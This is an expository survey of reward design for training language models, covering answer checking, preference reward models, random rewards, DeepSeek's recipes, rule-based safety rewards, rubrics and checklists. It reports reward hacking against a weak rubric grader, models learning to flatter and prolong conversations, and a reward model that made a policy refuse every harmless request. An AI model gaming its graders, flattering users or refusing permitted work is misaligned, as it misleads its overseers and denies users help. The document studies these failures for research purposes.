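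Even so, almost three-fifths of the total rise on both chat benchmarks came before training used any preference reward model. That early rise came largely from examples that people had rewritten or DeepSeek-V3 had produced, which already reflected human preferences. The finished model also never regained R1-Zero's scores on GPQA and CNMO. The nine-point gap on CNMO is large, but the competition has few problems, so the gap may be due to chance. If the gaps are real, making the model readable and helpful lowered its scores on these two benchmarks.

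### Random rewards also raised scores

The rise on AIME looks like proof that rewarding correct answers teaches mathematics. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found a reason for doubt. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which initially solved 49.4% of the competition problems in MATH-500, with several rewards that should have taught it nothing. Shao and colleagues reported these gains:

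| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| Chance | 21.4 points |
| An answer in the required format | 13.8 points |

Training with random rewards produced almost three-quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers. This is puzzling at first, because a random reward is as likely to raise the probability of any answer as to lower it, so the effects should cancel out.

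The later conference version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes this to the way GRPO, like PPO, clips its updates. With the usual setting, training stops pushing up a token's probability once it reaches 1.2 times its previous value. A token with a probability of 10% can rise to 12%, but a token at 90% would reach its limit only at 108%, so clipping never restricts its rise. Random rewards push both tokens up and down equally often, but clipping limits the rare token's increases. Over many updates, the model does more of what it already tended to do.

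For Qwen2.5-Math, that happened to be useful. The model often writes Python code as part of its reasoning, and it is more accurate when it does, even though nothing runs the code. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a post on the paper, reports that spurious rewards raised the share of answers with code from about 65% to over 90%. Other models had no equally helpful habit to amplify. OLMo2-7B improved substantially only when correct answers earned the reward. In a follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the same team found an irrelevant prompt that improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 19.4% over the default prompt without any training, so the score before training had evidently understated what the model could do.

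Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test, which is how *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) accounts for results of this kind. If MATH-500's problems and solutions were in Qwen's pretraining data, any training that makes the model more likely to repeat what it remembers will raise the score, whatever the reward. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) claims to have located the layers of the network that switch the model from reasoning to recall. But it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This would also include questions the model solved by using code more often, so the method partly assumes what it is meant to show.

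*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes parts of both accounts. Its researchers believe that their training problems do not overlap with the data behind Qwen2.5-Math, though that doesn't rule out leaked test problems. They find that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the policy's answers are. Less variety can stabilise training, but it can also leave the policy stuck on a poor solution, so they don't regard less variety as a substitute for a real reward. These explanations need not exclude each other, since a habit of writing code and a memorised solution both predate reinforcement learning, and an uninformative reward can bring out either.

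A researcher who had tested only the correct-answer reward on the Qwen model would have credited it with a 29-point gain, when at most about 8 of those points depended on the answers being correct. The same mistake is possible whenever a narrow reward and a preference reward are compared on a Qwen model, as they were in several of the experiments on length, word overlap and constraints. If both rewards mostly bring out abilities the model already has, they will look equally good. Chang and colleagues guarded against this by also training with a random reward, but most other teams had no such control.

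DeepSeek did not report a random-reward run for R1-Zero either, but there are good reasons to credit its reward with most of the gain. Accuracy on AIME improved over thousands of steps to five times its starting level, whereas Shao and colleagues trained for 300 steps. Clipping bias is also unlikely to have contributed much to the first round of reinforcement learning for R1, where DeepSeek used a far looser limit than usual. A token could rise to 11 times its previous probability, so any token above about 9% could rise to 100% without reaching the limit.

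Memorised test answers can't explain all of R1's results, because it solved 75% of the problems in AIME 2025, a competition held after its release. DeepSeek also repeated the R1-Zero method on Qwen2-Math-7B, which predates the first reasoning models and so couldn't have had their output in its training text. The resulting model solved 22.3% of AIME 2024 and 18.1% of AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for the Qwen team's own instruct version. This is useful evidence that the gains didn't come from leaked reasoning. However, Qwen2-Math-7B is a predecessor of the model that Shao and colleagues improved with random rewards, so it isn't ideal for showing that rewarding correct answers made the difference.

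### Has DeepSeek dropped preference data?

R1-Zero is the clearest case of a large model trained without any preference reward. DeepSeek treated it as a research result and a source of examples for R1. Other developers still used people's reactions at the time, as OpenAI did when it updated GPT-4o.

For its next major generation of models, DeepSeek stopped training reward models that output a single score, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Programs and test cases still check tasks with verifiable answers. For other tasks, the policy, which is the language model being trained, grades each answer using a written rubric. DeepSeek uses reinforcement learning to train it to judge and answer well at the same time. This rubric-based grading replaces R1's helpfulness model, though rubrics have problems of their own.

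The self-grading method still uses human data, which *DeepSeek-V4* describes as "a minimal set of diverse human annotations", without giving their number or saying whether they are comparisons, grades or something else. DeepSeek claims that the method performs better than a conventional reward model, but its account of the method includes no experiment comparing the two. Such an experiment would be valuable because a policy that grades its own answers may miss the kinds of mistakes it tends to make. The choice of self-grading is also somewhat surprising, because DeepSeek had warned in the R1 paper that a policy exploits a reward more easily when a model assigns it.

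The final model never trains on these rewards directly. DeepSeek first trains more than ten specialists, for fields such as mathematics and programming, each with its own supervised examples and rewards. It then combines them by distillation, in which one model learns to imitate others. The combined model writes its own answers, and training lowers

loss = w₁ · KL( policy ‖ specialist 1 ) + w₂ · KL( policy ‖ specialist 2 ) + …

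where the weights reflect how important each specialist is. This is closely related to ordinary reinforcement learning. By the earlier derivation of the ideal policy, if a specialist had reached the optimum for its reward, imitating it perfectly would give the same result as training on that reward. Any preferences the specialists have learned, from rubrics or from human annotations, therefore pass into the final model.

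DeepSeek had found earlier that imitation can work better than a reward for smaller models. Qwen2.5-32B solved 47.0% of AIME 2024 after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on correct answers and other automatic checks, and 72.6% when trained on the 800,000 examples for Dev3 instead. A smaller developer may therefore get better results by training its model to imitate one trained with verifiable rewards than by using the rewards itself, but its model will also copy the other model's behavior beyond mathematics.

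The table sets the DeepSeek recipes beside that of Tülu 3.

| Recipe | Narrow automatic rewards | Other judgements of quality | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 (2024) | Correct mathematics answers, constraints | Preference pairs, in the DPO stage before RLVR | GPT-4o |
| R1-Zero (2025) | Correct answers, passed tests, format | None | – |
| R1 (2025) | The same, plus language consistency | Preference reward for helpfulness, last 400 steps | DeepSeek-V3 |
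| | | Safety reward, last 400 steps | Not disclosed |
| DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | Correct answers, passed tests, length penalties | Rubric grades, while training the specialists | The policy itself, with some human annotations (number not disclosed) |

Few developers have relied as heavily on verifiable rewards as DeepSeek, which makes it a favourable case for replacement, though one company's recipes can't settle the question for the industry. Apart from R1-Zero, every model in the table still learned from a person's or a model's judgement of whole answers. In Tülu 3 and R1, models already made the comparisons that people made in the original form of RLHF. DeepSeek-V4 replaces the comparisons with grades, but deciding which of two essays or conversations is better still depends on a judgement that no program can check.

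## A controlled comparison of answer checking and preference rewards

When DeepSeek added preference rewards near the end of R1's training, it also added the general prompts they were used on. The rise in chat scores could therefore have come from the new reward, the new prompts or both. Most comparisons have this problem, because developers usually pair mathematics problems with an answer checker and chat prompts with a reward model. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the prompts and the reward separately in *GRLO*. Unless stated otherwise, the results here come from the latest version of their paper, now called *Where and What to Reward?*

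### Five combinations of prompts and reward

The main runs all started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters and no training as an assistant. Each run used about 5,000 prompts of one kind:

- mathematics problems with one correct answer
- questions from mixed subjects, also with one correct answer, such as how much work friction does on a dragged mass
- chat requests with no stored answer, such as a request for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong

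The reward was either a check of the final answer or the score of a reward model from the Skywork family, whose developers used both people and AI models to prepare its preference data. Chat requests have no correct answer to check, so they could only be paired with the preference reward, which leaves five combinations.

The two mathematics runs used the same problems in the same order and differed only in the reward. The optimiser was always PPO, with 60 rounds of 1,024 prompts and one answer per prompt. Holding the optimiser fixed matters because switching from PPO to GRPO lowered the AlpacaEval score from 45.8 to 34.9 in the first version of the paper, which used different chat prompts.

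The training objective had no KL penalty, so it did not constrain properties that the reward did not measure. The AIME scores in the table are averages over the 2024, 2025 and 2026 competitions, and the AlpacaEval scores are corrected for length.

| Prompts | Reward | MATH-500 | AIME | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 71.6 | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | Answer check | 79.8 | 14.3 | 29.9 |
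| Mathematics | Preference | 78.8 | 12.5 | 34.3 |
| Mixed subjects | Answer check | 77.6 | 12.1 | 35.1 |
| Mixed subjects | Preference | 78.6 | 11.4 | 47.8 |
| Chat | Preference | 79.2 | 11.7 | 61.2 |

All five trained models scored within about two points of each other on MATH-500, although only 4.4% of the chat prompts were about mathematics or statistics. The model trained with answer checking on mathematics did slightly better than the others on AIME, but the three AIME competitions have only 90 problems in total. The models also scored about the same on HumanEval, a programming test that none of them had trained for, with 82.9% for answer checking on mathematics and 82.3% for the preference reward on chat.

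The two rewards led to clearly different scores on the chat benchmarks. On Arena-Hard, the starting model scored 26.5, the model trained with answer checking on mathematics scored 64.2, and the model trained with the preference reward on chat scored 79.4.

### How much depends on the prompts

The reward explains only part of the 31-point gap on AlpacaEval between answer checking on mathematics and the preference reward on chat. On mathematics prompts, switching from answer checking to the preference reward added only 4.4 points on AlpacaEval and 1.6 on Arena-Hard. On mixed subjects, the same switch added 12.7 points on AlpacaEval. Keeping the preference reward and moving from mathematics to chat prompts added 26.9 points on AlpacaEval.

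A plausible reason is that solutions to a mathematics problem differ little in the qualities that matter in conversation, such as tone and what they include. A reward model can only reinforce differences among the answers it scores.

Answer checking therefore does worse at chat partly because developers can't apply it to chat prompts. Other narrow automatic rewards can work for chat. Jiang and colleagues used keyword and style checks on open-ended prompts and got slightly better results than with a reward model.

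Scores also rose with more chat prompts. With 1,000 of them and a quarter of the training, the preference reward reached 34.8 on AlpacaEval, about the same as the answer checkers reached with 5,000 prompts of their own. With 3,000 chat prompts, it reached 46.4. MATH-500 changed much less, from 76.4 with 1,000 chat prompts to 79.2 with 5,000. Yin and colleagues point out that the larger sets also got more rounds of training, so this comparison can't separate the effects of more data and longer training.

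### Why checking mathematics answers improved chat

In the mathematics run with the answer checker, the model's AlpacaEval score rose from 4.3 to 29.9, even though the reward did not measure chat quality. How far this result applies to other models depends on what this model learned.

Much of the gain probably came from learning to give a proper answer and stop. The starting model hit the 4,096-token limit on 25.6% of Arena-Hard prompts, and after training on mathematics this fell to 3.2%. Its AlpacaEval answers also shortened from an average of 668 tokens to about 440.

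After one pass through the mathematics problems, the model solved 7.3% of HumanEval, and after five passes it solved 81.1%. A model can't learn to program that quickly from mathematics problems, so it must already have had most of the skill. Over the same period, its AlpacaEval score rose from 3.0 to 27.2, then by less than three points in the remaining ten passes. When the model was trained on chat with the preference reward, its score was 42.4 after five passes and kept rising to 61.2.

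The gain nearly disappeared when the starting model was already an assistant. Answer checking on mathematics raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's AlpacaEval score only from 20.8 to 23.3. Training with the preference reward raised it to 29.9 using the same mathematics prompts and to 35.1 using chat prompts.

One result from the first version of the paper counts against this explanation. Supervised training on 5,000 open-ended examples should also teach a model to answer and stop, but it brought Qwen3-4B-Base only to 7.6 on AlpacaEval. The examples may have been a poor fit for the model, since its MATH-500 score fell from 73.6 to 46.2.

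Better answering habits may also explain part of the improvement in mathematics. A model judge sorted the wrong answers on MATH-500 into format errors and reasoning errors, and almost all of the improvement came from fewer reasoning errors. But the researchers counted endless repetition and restated problems as reasoning errors, so that category includes failures to answer. Shao and colleagues also found that Qwen models can improve at mathematics when trained with random rewards. The similar MATH-500 scores are therefore weak evidence that a preference reward teaches mathematics as well as an answer checker does. They fit at least as well with the idea that a short training run with either reward brings out skills the model already has.

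### Using both rewards

Yin and colleagues also combined the two kinds of training, either mixing the prompts in one run or doing one stage after the other.

| Training | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference reward on chat only | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| **Mixed in one run** | | | |
| Preference reward on mathematics and chat | 78.6 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Answer check on mixed subjects, preference reward on chat | 77.6 | 43.6 | 72.9 |
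| **One stage after the other** | | | |
| Answer check on mathematics, then preference reward on chat | 83.2 | 48.8 | 80.3 |
| Answer check on mixed subjects, then preference reward on chat | 80.0 | 50.1 | 81.6 |
| Preference reward on chat, then answer check on mathematics | 80.4 | 52.2 | 80.2 |
| Preference reward on chat, then answer check on mixed subjects | 79.6 | 60.4 | 78.7 |

Training first with rewards from checking mathematics answers, and then on chat, gave the best MATH-500 score. But every two-stage run had twice as much training as the other runs, so the order may not explain the result.

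Training on mathematics after chat lowered the AlpacaEval score by nine points but did not lower the Arena-Hard score. Two runs of the mathematics and chat mixture differed by 1.5 points on AlpacaEval, so the nine-point drop is probably more than chance. But without a drop on Arena-Hard, it is hard to say that the answers got worse in general.

Larger projects have faced the same choice. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes a family of reasoning models from the chip maker NVIDIA, puts RLHF before all the stages with verifiable rewards. RLHF reduces wordiness and repetition, which helps the model finish its reasoning within the length limit. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) concludes that no order is best for every model. It also describes a conflict between strict instruction following and human preferences, much like the one Pyatkin and colleagues found with constraint rewards. It uses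 distillation to recover benchmark scores that may have dropped during earlier, more specialised stages.

Checkable tasks may also help build better preference rewards. *CodeScaler* (2026) reports that a reward model trained only on code scored 83.0 at judging chat answers on the RM-Bench benchmark, compared with 80.6 for an 8B Skywork model. The gain is small, and it was measured on the reward model itself rather than on a policy trained with it.

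### Do the results depend on the judge?

Qwen2-72B-Instruct judged the responses on both chat benchmarks. If it favors the same kinds of responses as the reward model, it will overrate a policy trained on that reward. Yin and colleagues also had Gemini 3.8 Flash judge three of the models, and they corrected the Arena-Hard scores for length and formatting.

| Measure | Answer check on mathematics | Preference reward on chat |
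|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 29.9 | 61.2 |
| AlpacaEval, judged by Gemini | 8.9 | 21.9 |
| Arena-Hard | 64.2 | 79.4 |
| Arena-Hard, corrected for style | 62.8 | 77.0 |
| Arena-Hard, judged by Gemini | 32.8 | 40.5 |

The order stayed the same each time, but the gap on AlpacaEval shrank from 31 points to 13, so the direction of the result is much more certain than its size. Correcting for style made little difference, even though the chat policy wrote much longer answers, averaging 729 tokens on AlpacaEval.

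The pattern also held for Qwen3-8B-Base. Training on mathematics with answer checking gave scores of 82.4 on MATH-500, 35.6 on AlpacaEval, and 69.0 on Arena-Hard. Training on chat with the preference reward gave 81.0, 63.6, and 85.1 on the same benchmarks. Other reward models gave similar results, but they came from the same Skywork family and may share its biases.

No people rated the answers. Two model judges can share a bias that people don't have, so it is uncertain how much of the preference reward's advantage people would notice.

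### Starting from a model that can already chat

In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen compared the two kinds of training on a model that had already learned to answer. Llama-3.1-8B first imitated about 6,000 answers by Gemini 2.5 Flash. One version learned to write out a plan before each answer, and another answered directly. Each then had 120 steps of GRPO on one of three sets of prompts:

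- about 8,200 mathematics problems with an answer checker
- about 7,100 real users' requests with a preference reward, which the researchers describe as learned from human preferences
- both, in alternating batches

These results are for the version that plans. WildBench scores run from −100 to 100, and 0 means the answers are about as good as GPT-4's.

| Reinforcement learning | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval | WildBench |
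|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 29.7 | −1.6 |
| Answer check on mathematics | 24.7 | 28.5 | −1.8 |
| Preference reward on chat | 19.4 | 52.3 | 38.1 |
| Both | 24.0 | 39.0 | 33.2 |

This time, training with checked mathematics answers did not improve chat, and training with the preference reward barely improved mathematics. The chat result agrees with the small gain on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The mathematics result is less general, because in the version that answers directly, training on chat raised MATH-500 from 13.0 to 18.8, more than half the gain from training on mathematics.

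The combined run kept most of the mathematics gain but less than half of the AlpacaEval gain. Only half of its steps were on chat, which may explain part of the shortfall.

The same researchers also tested a model that another team had trained on mathematics directly from the base model Qwen2.5-7B. It scored 35.4 on AlpacaEval, up from about 4.5 for the base model, a gain very close to the jump from 4.3 to 29.9. The researchers' own preference training from the same base model reached 54.0.

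Preference training lowered the planning model's score on IFEval, the test of checkable instructions, from 56.0 to 36.4. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that a reward model can't reliably detect whether an answer obeys an instruction such as avoiding commas. The planning model also became more likely to praise its own answer (by 22 percentage points) and to end with a remark designed to keep the user talking (by 23 points). When the researchers added a bonus for the word "absolutely", it appeared in about 95% of the answers from both versions within 100 training steps.

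People ranked some of the planning version's answers against those of the direct version and a larger model, without knowing which model had written each one. Neither 8B version had trained on mathematics, so the ranking doesn't show whether people prefer the results of preference training to those of answer checking.

### Stronger transfer from a longer mathematics run

Both of these experiments were short. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used an answer checker to train two larger models on 48,000 mathematics problems. The models were Gemma-3-12B-IT, which was already an assistant, and Qwen3-14B-Base, which was not. Each run used about 1.6 million sampled answers, compared with about 61,000 in a single-stage run by Yin and colleagues.

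| Test | Qwen3-14B-Base | Gemma-3-12B-IT |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
| WildGuardTest (refusal accuracy) | 74.0 → 66.3 | 77.1 → 75.9 |

The rise on CoQA is striking and occurred even in the model that was already an assistant. But CoQA tests short answers about a passage and scores them by their overlap with a reference, so wordy answers lose points. Some of the gain may come from shorter answers, and the test provides little evidence about advice or essays. The experiment also had no run with a preference reward for comparison.

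Cheng and colleagues explain such mixed results with a model in which a policy first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Training on one kind of task favours the strategies that work there, and similar prompts inherit those preferences. In their idealised case, the chance of picking a suitable strategy on a new task becomes

P(favoured and suitable) / P(favoured)

where both probabilities come from the model before training.

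Suppose a model rambles in response to 60% of new requests, answers and stops in 30%, and declines in 10%. Mathematics training then favours only answering and stopping, until the model does so every time. The chance of a suitable response to an ordinary question rises from 30% to 100%, while for a dangerous request, which the model should decline, it falls from 10% to zero. This example extends a theory about ways of reasoning to types of response, and the theory itself rests on strong simplifying assumptions. But the example shows how the same training could improve conversation and weaken refusals.

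Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training raised its CoQA score further, to 61.1, but lowered its IFEval score to 56.7. The starting model also matters, since Gemma's IFEval score hardly changed after training on the same mathematics problems as Qwen. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) had found similar variation among more than 20 reasoning models, only some of which improved on other tasks as well as mathematics.

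Qwen lost almost eight points in refusal accuracy, and the models in the controlled comparison could have had a similar loss. Yin and colleagues gave those models no safety training and did not measure refusals, so the chat gains from the answer checker, and the larger gains from the preference reward, do not rule it out.

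## Lists of rules and criteria as the reward

Each narrow automatic reward leaves most qualities of an answer unmeasured, so developers can reward many qualities at once. A developer lists the qualities, a model checks an answer against each item, and the reward combines the results. Each item is narrow, but a long enough list might cover most of what people consider when they pick the better of two answers. OpenAI built such a list to teach models when to refuse a request, and researchers have since had models write a separate list for every prompt.

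### Rules for refusing and complying

An assistant should decline to write malware but should answer "How can I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a program. A model trained on human preference data can learn this distinction badly. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that refused every harmless request in the test because the human comparisons for such requests included too few low-rated refusals. The paper also describes labellers who favoured responses that gave people in distress a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help users in other countries.

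Mu and colleagues started instead from a written policy on which requests the model should answer, refuse briefly or decline with sympathy. They split the desired behaviour into yes-or-no statements, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response contains judgmental language". Rules then rank responses by which statements are true of them. If the model should refuse, a refusal without judgmental language is ideal, a judgmental one is less good, and complying is unacceptable.

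A grader model reads the request and the answer and estimates the probability φ that each statement is true. The total reward is

R_total = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

where R_helpful comes from a reward model trained on people's comparisons of helpfulness, and n is between 18 and 23, depending on the kind of request. (A few of the φ values are probabilities of a whole class, such as "ideal".)

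To fit the weights, the researchers had a model write four answers of known rank to each of about 6,700 prompts. For every pair of answers with different ranks, fitting lowers the loss

max( 0, 1 + R_total(worse) − R_total(better) )

which reaches zero once the better answer leads by at least one point. Suppose the helpfulness model gives a dangerous answer 2 points and a polite refusal 0.5. The rules then have to add at least 2.5 points more to the refusal than to the dangerous answer. With so few weights, the fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

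The method needed only 518 human-labelled answers, which the researchers used to improve the grader's instructions. It also needed a capable grader. The largest model judged the statements correctly 94% of the time, compared with 44% for the smallest.

### Results against human safety data

For comparison, Mu and colleagues trained a reward model on the same helpfulness data plus experienced annotators' ratings of safety answers. They first had to add low-rated refusals by hand to stop the model from refusing everything. Members of the team then judged answers from each policy without knowing which policy had produced them. The last column shows how often a separate classifier, Llama Guard 2, flagged answers to unsafe requests from real users.

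| Reward | Unsafe answers | Needless refusals | Flagged by Llama Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 6.4% | 1.9% | 14.3% |
| Helpfulness and human safety data | 0.0% | 15.3% | 1.2% |
| Helpfulness and rules | 2.7% | 3.0% | 4.8% |

Training with the rules produced four-fifths fewer needless refusals than training with the human data, but more unsafe answers. Mu and colleagues combine the two error rates into one score, which was 97.1 for the rules and 91.7 for the human data. The score weights both errors equally, so a developer who worries more about unsafe answers could reasonably choose the human data. Many of the harmless requests came from a benchmark of questions that sound dangerous, so needless refusals would probably be rarer in ordinary use.

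The rules supplemented a preference reward. When the researchers dropped the helpfulness score for safety prompts and used the rules alone, needless refusals rose slightly. Adding the rules to the over-cautious reward model trained on human safety data cut needless refusals by about 16 percentage points. Mu and colleagues expect rules to be harder to write for subjective tasks such as essays. They suggest using rules for specific requirements, such as avoiding slang, and human preferences for qualities such as coherence.

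### A rubric for each prompt

Rules about refusals can apply to thousands of requests, but a good answer about kidney disease has little in common with one about solubility. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, therefore had a model write a rubric for each question. The model read the question and a reference answer, then wrote a list of criteria and labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall, meaning a mistake to avoid. These labels carry weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. In the simplest version, GPT-4o-mini decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is

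total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

An answer checker is the special case of a rubric with one criterion.

Suppose someone asks what to do after burning a hand on a hot pan. One answer gives the main steps in 40 words. The other takes 500 words, includes a history of burn treatment and recommends toothpaste, which does not help. With an invented rubric of five items, they score as follows:

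| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to cool the burn under running water | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Says to take off any rings | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Says when to see a doctor | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests covering the burn with cling film | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Avoids recommending ice or butter | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Reward | | 3.3 / 3.6 = 0.92 | 3.6 / 3.6 = 1.00 |

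The long answer wins, although most people would prefer the short one. With a sixth criterion against false advice, weighted 1.0, the short answer would win by 0.93 to 0.78. But whoever writes the rubric has to think of that criterion, and the grader has to mark the toothpaste advice as false.

Adding up criteria also allows an answer to make up for missing a major point by meeting minor ones. An answer that omits the advice about water but meets the other four criteria gets 0.72, while one that gives only that advice and avoids the pitfall gets 0.53. Gunjal and colleagues tried a version without this problem, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and then gives the answer a single score from 1 to 10. This version gave the best results overall, so the criteria were evidently more useful for guiding an overall judgement than as separate scores to add up.

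To compare sources of criteria, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. They tested it on 1,000 others. The judge gave a single score in every row, and the rows differed only in the material it could consult.

| What the judge consulted | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
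| A model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| A model's rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

When models had a good answer to work from, they wrote rubrics about as useful as the physicians'. In separate runs, a single list of general criteria used for every prompt did worse than rubrics written for each question.

None of the runs used a reward model trained on comparisons, so this experiment doesn't show that rubrics can replace preferences. HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, so it favours policies trained to satisfy rubrics. Better evidence is that training with rubrics also raised scores on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, by up to 7% relative to training with a judge that had nothing to consult.

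### Checklists against preference reward models

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared checklist rewards with preference rewards in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. They took 130,000 instructions from real conversations and had small models write answers of varying quality to each. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then listed the ways an answer could fail, turned them into yes-or-no questions and rated the importance of each from 0 to 100. For example, an instruction to translate a sentence into Spanish produced one question about whether the text is in Spanish and another about whether the translation is accurate and complete.

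The same large model scored each answer 25 times on every checklist item, from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the scores. If a program could check an item exactly, they included its verdict in the average. They labelled the answer with the higher weighted total as the better of each pair, then trained the policy on these pairs with DPO. For comparison, they also labelled pairs with two preference reward models and with the large model's overall score without a checklist.

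InFoBench, like IFEval and FollowBench, tests whether answers meet stated requirements. The Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval scores are corrected for style and length, respectively.

| Source of the pairs | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.5 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Checklists | 72.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 48.4 | 37.1 |
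| Same judge, no checklist | 68.9 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| Skywork reward model, 27B | 68.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM reward model, 8B | 70.2 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 46.4 | 38.1 |

The title claims too much, because checklists did best only on the three tests of stated requirements, which resemble checklists themselves. The Skywork reward model did best on both tests of general chat. The most convincing result is that the same judge did worse on all five tests without a checklist, so breaking the judgement into questions helped, at least with this judge.

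Checklist training also depended on starting with a model that was already a good assistant. The best checklist run from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 27.1 on Arena-Hard, below the 42.8 that the instruct version scored before any checklist training.

Using programs and the judge together scored 75.3 on FollowBench, compared with 73.6 for programs alone and 73.8 for the judge alone. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes similar results on a broader scale, where training with an answer checker for questions with one answer and rubrics for open questions did better than training with either reward alone.

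Checklists predicted the better answer in existing pairs least accurately on safety. They picked the right answer in 71% of RewardBench's safety pairs, compared with 93% for Skywork. Viswanathan and colleagues say their method is no substitute for safety training.

### Turning people's comments into criteria

When someone picks answer A over answer B, the choice doesn't show why. In *RLBFF* (reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback), Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) kept human feedback but recovered the reasons from written comments.

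Their data contained comments by more than 7,000 people on pairs of answers to about 40,000 prompts. DeepSeek-V3 extracted principles from each comment, marked each principle yes or no, and included the words that supported it. For example, it would extract "includes inline comments: no" from a remark that some code would be better with inline comments. The researchers kept a principle only if every other person who had commented on the same answer had made a similar point. This reduced 1.2 million principles to about 100,000. Three volunteers checked 126 of them, and their majority judgment matched the extraction 89% of the time.

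A reward model learns to predict the yes or no from the prompt, the answer and the principle. Its score is

log P(yes) − log P(no)

A developer can therefore ask the reward model about clarity, accuracy or any other principle. Wang, Zeng and colleagues compared it with a standard Bradley–Terry reward model trained on people's choices between the same answers. In PrincipleBench, people labelled which of two answers met a given principle, such as clarity or the absence of repetition.

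| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | PrincipleBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 78.5 | 68.9 | 89.5 |
| RLBFF, immediate verdict | 83.6 | 76.3 | 91.6 |
| RLBFF, reasons before its verdict | 86.2 | 81.4 | 83.8 |

Part of the advantage comes from telling the RLBFF models what to look for, because the researchers chose a suitable principle for each test category. When they used "accuracy of information" for every category, the immediate version scored 81.9 on RM-Bench and 70.9 on JudgeBench. It still beat the Bradley–Terry model, but by much less.

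The reasoning version did best on the two benchmarks that mostly test correctness and worst on PrincipleBench. The researchers suspect that its starting model, trained to reason about mathematics and code, gives too much weight to correctness. Even a grader that reasons well may therefore judge something other than the criterion it was given, however clear that criterion is.

They also used the reasoning version to train Qwen3-32B with GRPO. The reward model scored each answer on the principle attached to its prompt, but the policy's input did not include the principle. On Arena-Hard v2, a harder successor to Arena-Hard, the policy's score rose from 44.0 to 55.6, compared with 47.5 for training on the Bradley–Terry reward. On WildBench, it rose from 67.6 to 70.3, while the Bradley–Terry reward produced no gain. Since the Bradley–Terry model doesn't reason before scoring, the principles may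 not explain the whole difference.

Even so, this is the best evidence here that narrow criteria can combine into something like a preference. People had supplied more than 1,400 different principles in their own words, and the policy had to do well on whichever one might apply.

### Graders that can be fooled

The reward depends on whether the grader judges that a response meets each criterion. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with two different graders. GPT-4o-mini, the grader Gunjal and colleagues had used, agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel on 92% of the criteria in each domain.

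At regular checkpoints, the researchers took the criteria that the training grader had just begun to credit and measured what share of them, by weight, the whole panel rejected.

| Grader in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39% → 65% | 63% → 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weaker grader, the reward was still rising at the end of training, but most of the new credit was false. The medical policy trained with this grader peaked on HealthBench at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger grader, the medical policy kept improving to the last checkpoint.

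Both graders made the same kinds of mistake. In about a third of the cases, they gave credit to an answer that met only part of a criterion. In another third, they gave credit for something the answer only implied, or accepted a claim without the reason or qualification the criterion required. In the rest, they accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. For example, an answer that only mentioned water could get credit for the rubric item "cool the burn under running water for 20 minutes".

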